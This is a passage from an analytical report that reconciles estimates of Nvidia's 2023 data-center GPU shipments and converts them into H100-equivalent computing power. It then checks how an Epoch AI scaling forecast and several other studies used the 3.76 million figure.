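| 60% | GPUs, TPUs and other accelerators shipped in 2023 | Calculated from TechInsights' figures in CRN |
| 56% | Nvidia's flagship GPUs and Google's TPUs shipped in 2023 | Calculated from Epoch AI |
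| Over 60% | Total computing power of AI chips from all major designers, 2022 to 2025 | Epoch AI |

Google's TPUs make the largest difference, accounting for most of the drop from 98% to 60% in TechInsights' own numbers. Epoch AI's data give a similar 56%, but only because its counts for both companies are much lower. It counts 1.0 million TPUs for 2023, compared with TechInsights' 2 million, and even the high ends of its ranges total only 1.4 million. Nvidia's cheap cards cannot explain that gap. The cause is unknown, but TechInsights may overcount units in general.

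Nvidia's share of the same chips rises from 56% to 85% when measured by computing power, because the average TPU shipped that year was about a fifth as fast as an H100. The 85% is somewhat too high, since Epoch AI has no 2023 data for AMD, Amazon or Huawei. Epoch AI thinks these companies made up less than 10% of production in early 2024 and a smaller share before that, so including them should still leave Nvidia above 75%. The "over 60%" on Epoch AI's website does not conflict with a higher share in 2023, because it describes a later period, when Google and Amazon were making far more chips.

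Differences in which GPUs are counted explain the other two figures less well. TrendForce named only flagship products, such as the A100, H100 and AMD's MI250, and leaving out Nvidia's cheap cards increases AMD's share. But Epoch AI's figure for Nvidia's flagship GPUs in 2022 is about 770,000. To have 20% of the flagship market, AMD would have needed to ship about 190,000, and TechInsights' totals for 2022 leave 30,000 for all of Nvidia's rivals.

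The 65% comes from the other account of 2023 by TechInsights, which no obvious choice of denominator reconciles with the firm's GPU figures.

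## Turning shipments into an estimate of AI computing power

Estimating computing power from shipments requires weighting each chip by its speed. Weighted this way, the 3.76 million Nvidia GPUs in TechInsights' estimate for 2023 had the computing power of about 1.1 to 1.3 million H100s, roughly a third of the number shipped.

### The procedure

Analysts usually measure computing power in H100-equivalents. A chip's value is its peak speed divided by that of one H100. To estimate the installed stock, they split the year's shipments by chip model, convert each model to H100-equivalents, add the result to the previous year's stock and subtract the chips that owners retired:

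S(2023) = S(2022) + (n₁ × r₁ + n₂ × r₂ + …) − R

S is the installed stock at the end of the year, n is the number of units of each model, r is that model's speed relative to an H100, and R is the computing power of the retired chips.

Epoch AI's open database, *AI Chip Sales*, defines a chip's speed as its peak number of dense 8-bit operations per second. AI labs now widely use 8-bit numbers because their work needs less precision than other kinds of computing. "Dense" means that the chip carries out every multiplication. Nvidia's newer GPUs can skip half of the multiplications when the zeros in the data follow a fixed pattern, and Nvidia's data sheets often lead with this "sparse" speed, which is twice as high. Dividing an L4's sparse speed by an H100's dense speed would make the L4 look twice as fast as it is.

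The dense speeds in Nvidia's data sheets give these values:

| GPU | Trillion 8-bit operations per second | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| H100, H800 | 1,979 | 1.00 |
| A100, A800 | 624 | 0.32 |
| L4 | 242 | 0.12 |
| T4 | 130 | 0.07 |
| A2 | 36 | 0.02 |

Epoch AI also uses 0.32 for the A100.

Peak speed is only a rough guide to how useful a chip is, since many AI tasks depend on memory size and bandwidth (how fast the chip can read its memory). Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's data-center GPUs doubled every 1.43 years, while memory size and bandwidth took 3.3 to 3.4 years to double. Older chips are therefore closer to an H100 in memory than their H100-equivalents imply.

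### The 2023 shipments

Nvidia's revenue and prices imply that only about 1.2 million of the 3.76 million units were flagship GPUs and about 2.6 million were lower-end cards. Treating them all as H100s, which gives 3.76 million H100-equivalents, therefore overstates their computing power.

If all the flagships were H100s and the lower-end cards ranged from T4s to L4s, the total would be 1.4 to 1.5 million. But Nvidia was still selling A100s, which made up about 29% of flagship units at the prices used earlier. Including them lowers the total to between 1.1 and 1.3 million. A large number of A2s would lower it a little more.

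The last two rows of this table show what happens if TechInsights counted too many cheap cards. All figures are in millions.

| Assumed shipments | From flagships | From lower-end cards | Total H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.76 H100s | 3.76 | 0 | 3.76 |
| 1.2 H100s, 2.6 lower-end cards | 1.20 | 0.18 to 0.31 | 1.4 to 1.5 |
| 0.85 H100s, 0.35 A100s, 2.6 lower-end cards | 0.96 | 0.18 to 0.31 | 1.1 to 1.3 |
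| 0.96 H100s, 0.39 A100s, 1.0 lower-end cards | 1.08 | 0.07 to 0.12 | 1.2 |
| 1.03 H100s, 0.42 A100s, no lower-end cards | 1.16 | 0 | 1.2 |

The last three rows range from 1.45 to 3.8 million units but have almost the same computing power, because buyers got broadly similar peak speed per dollar across Nvidia's range. At $30,000 for an H100, $12,500 for an A100 and $2,500 for a T4 or L4, a million dollars bought about 25 to 50 H100-equivalents. Nvidia's revenue therefore largely determines the estimate, and the unit count adds little information.

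Epoch AI's figures, which cover only flagship GPUs, rose from 0.27 million H100-equivalents in 2022 to 1.10 million in 2023. By this measure, the computing power shipped grew about fourfold, while TechInsights' unit count rose by 42%.

### From one year's shipments to a stock

The stock at the end of 2023 also includes older chips. According to a series that Epoch AI published in 2025, Nvidia's chips could together perform about 3.3 × 10²⁰ operations per second in late 2021. If those are 16-bit operations, of which an H100 does about 10¹⁵ per second, that is 0.3 million H100-equivalents. Adding 0.27 million for 2022 and about 1.2 million for 2023 gives roughly 1.8 million H100-equivalents, before subtracting retired chips.

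Retirements make little difference. Epoch AI thinks a chip typically lasts three to six years, so most chips retired in 2023 dated from 2017 to 2020 and were slow by 2023 standards. In the 2025 series, the total for the V100's generation falls by about 30,000 H100-equivalents during 2023, presumably because of retirements. *AI Chip Sales* does not subtract retirements.

Ignoring retired chips should still be a reasonable shortcut, even though chips from 2022 and 2023 are now reaching retirement age. Epoch AI estimates the world's stock at around 20 million H100-equivalents in early 2026. Even if every flagship GPU that Nvidia shipped in those two years had already been retired, the stock would be only about 7% smaller.

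Chips can also sit in warehouses or unfinished data centers after delivery, so the computing power shipped by a given date is somewhat more than companies can use by then.

### Epoch AI's forecast for 2030

Epoch AI quoted TechInsights' Nvidia counts in *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), which examined whether developers could keep increasing the computation in their largest training runs about fourfold a year. Epoch AI concluded that by 2030 chipmakers could supply enough GPUs for a single training run using the equivalent of 100 million H100s, with a range of 20 to 400 million.

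The 3.76 million figure appears there as background, and the forecast is based on other numbers. Epoch AI assumed that GPU production would grow by 30% to 100% a year, limited by the supply of high-bandwidth memory and of the advanced packaging that joins it to the GPU. TSMC, for example, planned to raise its packaging capacity from about 14,500 wafers a month in December 2023 to about 34,000 a year later. Epoch AI also capped GPU production at a share of TSMC's wafer output and assumed that new chips would get 44% faster each year. It estimated that one developer could devote about 26% of the world's GPU stock to its largest training run.

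Epoch AI estimated the world's stock of AI computing power at the start of 2024, beginning with H100s. Omdia had counted 650,000 shipped to major companies, and Nvidia's revenue implied at most 1.6 million. Epoch AI then added other GPUs and Google's TPUs and reached a world total of 1.5 to 3.5 million H100-equivalents. Even the top of that range is below the 3.76 million GPUs that TechInsights attributed to Nvidia, so Epoch AI cannot have counted each of those GPUs as an H100.

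A crude version of the model shows how much that would have mattered. Suppose GPU production grows by 61% a year, the geometric middle of Epoch AI's range, and chips get 44% faster each year. If Nvidia's 2023 shipments were worth 1.1 million H100-equivalents, 26% of all the computing power shipped by the end of 2030 comes to about 180 million H100-equivalents, the same order of magnitude as Epoch AI's median. Starting from 3.76 million gives about 620 million, far above the top of its range.

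TechInsights did influence the forecast through its TPU counts, 1.5 million for 2022 and 2 million for 2023. Epoch AI used them to estimate that Google had between 0.4 and 1.4 million H100-equivalents. That estimate made Google the largest owner of AI chips, and Epoch AI took the 26% from Google's share of the total. Epoch AI's newer data include only about 0.2 million H100-equivalents of TPUs for 2023. Even with Google's older TPUs, its share in the 2024 study now looks too high.

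The forecast has held up well so far. If one training run uses 26% of the world's stock, a run on 100 million H100-equivalents implies a stock of about 385 million. The stock was 20 million in early 2026, so it has to grow by a factor of about 1.9 a year to reach that level by the end of 2030. Recent growth has been faster, and at a factor of 2.5 a year the stock would reach about 1.5 billion, enough for the top of the range. Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, a series of short findings, reports that packaging and high-bandwidth memory were the bottlenecks in 2025, as the study had assumed.

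Chips may not be the limit, though. The 2024 study expected developers to run short of electricity first.

### Other uses of the number

*Explained* (Zewe, 2025), an MIT News article on the environmental impact of generative AI, cites the 3.85 million GPUs just after describing the emissions and mining behind GPU manufacturing. A unit count is a better measure of manufacturing impact than of computing power, because a slow card may need nearly as much silicon as a fast one. The chip in a T4 is two-thirds the size of the one in an H100 (545 versus 814 square millimeters, by Nvidia's figures), but the T4 has only 7% of the speed.

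The count is still a rough measure of environmental burden. Unlike a T4, an H100 also needs high-bandwidth memory and an interposer, so multiplying 3.85 million by an H100's footprint would give far too high a total. The number of wafers would be a better basis. Epoch AI assumed in a 2024 study that one wafer yields 28 H100s, and at that rate 1.2 million flagship GPUs took about 43,000 wafers. Some of the cheaper cards also do work unrelated to generative AI, such as running virtual desktops.

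Vadari (2026), in *The Model Parking Tax*, uses the number to estimate how much electricity GPUs waste while they sit idle, ready to run a model. Vadari found that keeping a GPU ready took an extra 50 watts on an H100, 26 on an A100 and 66 on an L40S, and that the amount of data in its memory made almost no difference. To get an industry total, Vadari multiplies 3.76 million GPUs by 40 watts and assumes that they are idle 35% of the time, which gives 462 gigawatt-hours a year, with a range of 92 to 1,745.

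The calculation requires the number of GPUs installed, but 3.76 million is the number shipped in one year. By Epoch AI's count, Nvidia shipped about 9.5 million flagship GPUs between early 2022 and October 2025. With Vadari's other assumptions unchanged, those GPUs would waste about 1,160 gigawatt-hours a year. That result falls within Vadari's range only because the range allows for higher power and more idle time, since the largest stock Vadari considers is 6 million GPUs.

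A smaller error goes in the other direction. Most of the 3.76 million GPUs were probably cheap cards, and 40 extra watts is implausible for a T4, which draws 70 watts at full load.

Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, cite the 3.76 million in an appendix beside their own estimate that Nvidia shipped 15 to 20 million data-center GPUs over four years. They start from $472 billion of revenue and prices of $25,000 to $40,000 per GPU, but dividing the revenue by those prices gives 12 to 19 million, somewhat lower than their range. The revenue also looks too high. Nvidia's data-center revenue for fiscal 2023 to 2026 adds up to about $371 billion, including networking equipment. At the same prices, that would buy only 9 to 15 million GPUs, and fewer if networking were excluded.

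Known flagship sales also support this. Epoch AI's figure of 9.5 million flagship GPUs runs through October 2025, three months before the end of Nvidia's fiscal 2026. Nvidia earned about $62 billion from data centers in those three months. After subtracting networking, that is enough for perhaps another 1.3 million GPUs at around $40,000 each, which brings the total to about 11 million flagships in four years.

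An estimate of 15 to 20 million could still be right for all data-center GPUs. If Nvidia sold 2.5 million cheap cards a year, as TechInsights' count for 2023 implies, the four-year total would be about 20 million. But Guan and colleagues divide by flagship prices, which leaves out cards that sell for $2,500, so their estimate and the 3.76 million measure different things.

### How analysts estimate the stock now

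None of the recent estimates of the stock of AI computing power requires a total count of data-center GPUs. Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's chip sales by dividing revenue by price for each model. For Google, it starts from what the company pays Broadcom for TPUs, and for Huawei, it relies on other analysts' counts. It is most confident in its Nvidia estimates and least confident in its Amazon estimates. Most of its ranges extend above and below the central estimate by a factor of about 1.5.

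With these methods, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the cumulative total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026. Nvidia's 2023 shipments amounted to less than a tenth of that.

Epoch AI has published several growth rates, which differ partly because they measure different things:

| What grew | Period | Growth per year | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
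| Installed computing power of Nvidia chips | Since 2019 | 2.3 times | 2025 |
| Computing power sold per quarter, all major designers | Since 2022 | 3.3 times | January 2026 |
| Computing power sold per quarter, all major designers | During 2023 | About 6 times | October 2026 |
| Computing power sold per quarter, all major designers | Since 2024 | About 2.5 times | October 2026 |
| Total computing capacity | Latest year | 2.6 times | November 2026 |

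Epoch AI describes its figure of 3.3 times a year since 2022 as growth in total capacity, but it fitted the trend to quarterly sales. The estimate's 90% confidence interval is 2.7 to 4.1. The rate since 2024 is lower, at 2.5 times a year, which means new capacity doubles about every nine months. The rates differ partly because the longer period includes the surge of 2023, when Nvidia began selling H100s in large numbers.

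Epoch AI sees some signs that growth has slowed further since 2024, but they are not statistically significant. They may also reflect a gap between chip generations, since Nvidia had not yet recorded any sales of its new Rubin chips in the quarter that ended in July 2026. Google's purchases were still rising quickly. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, with as much computing power as 2 million H100s. That is more than all of Nvidia's 2023 shipments provided, from about a fifth as many units as TechInsights counted for that year.
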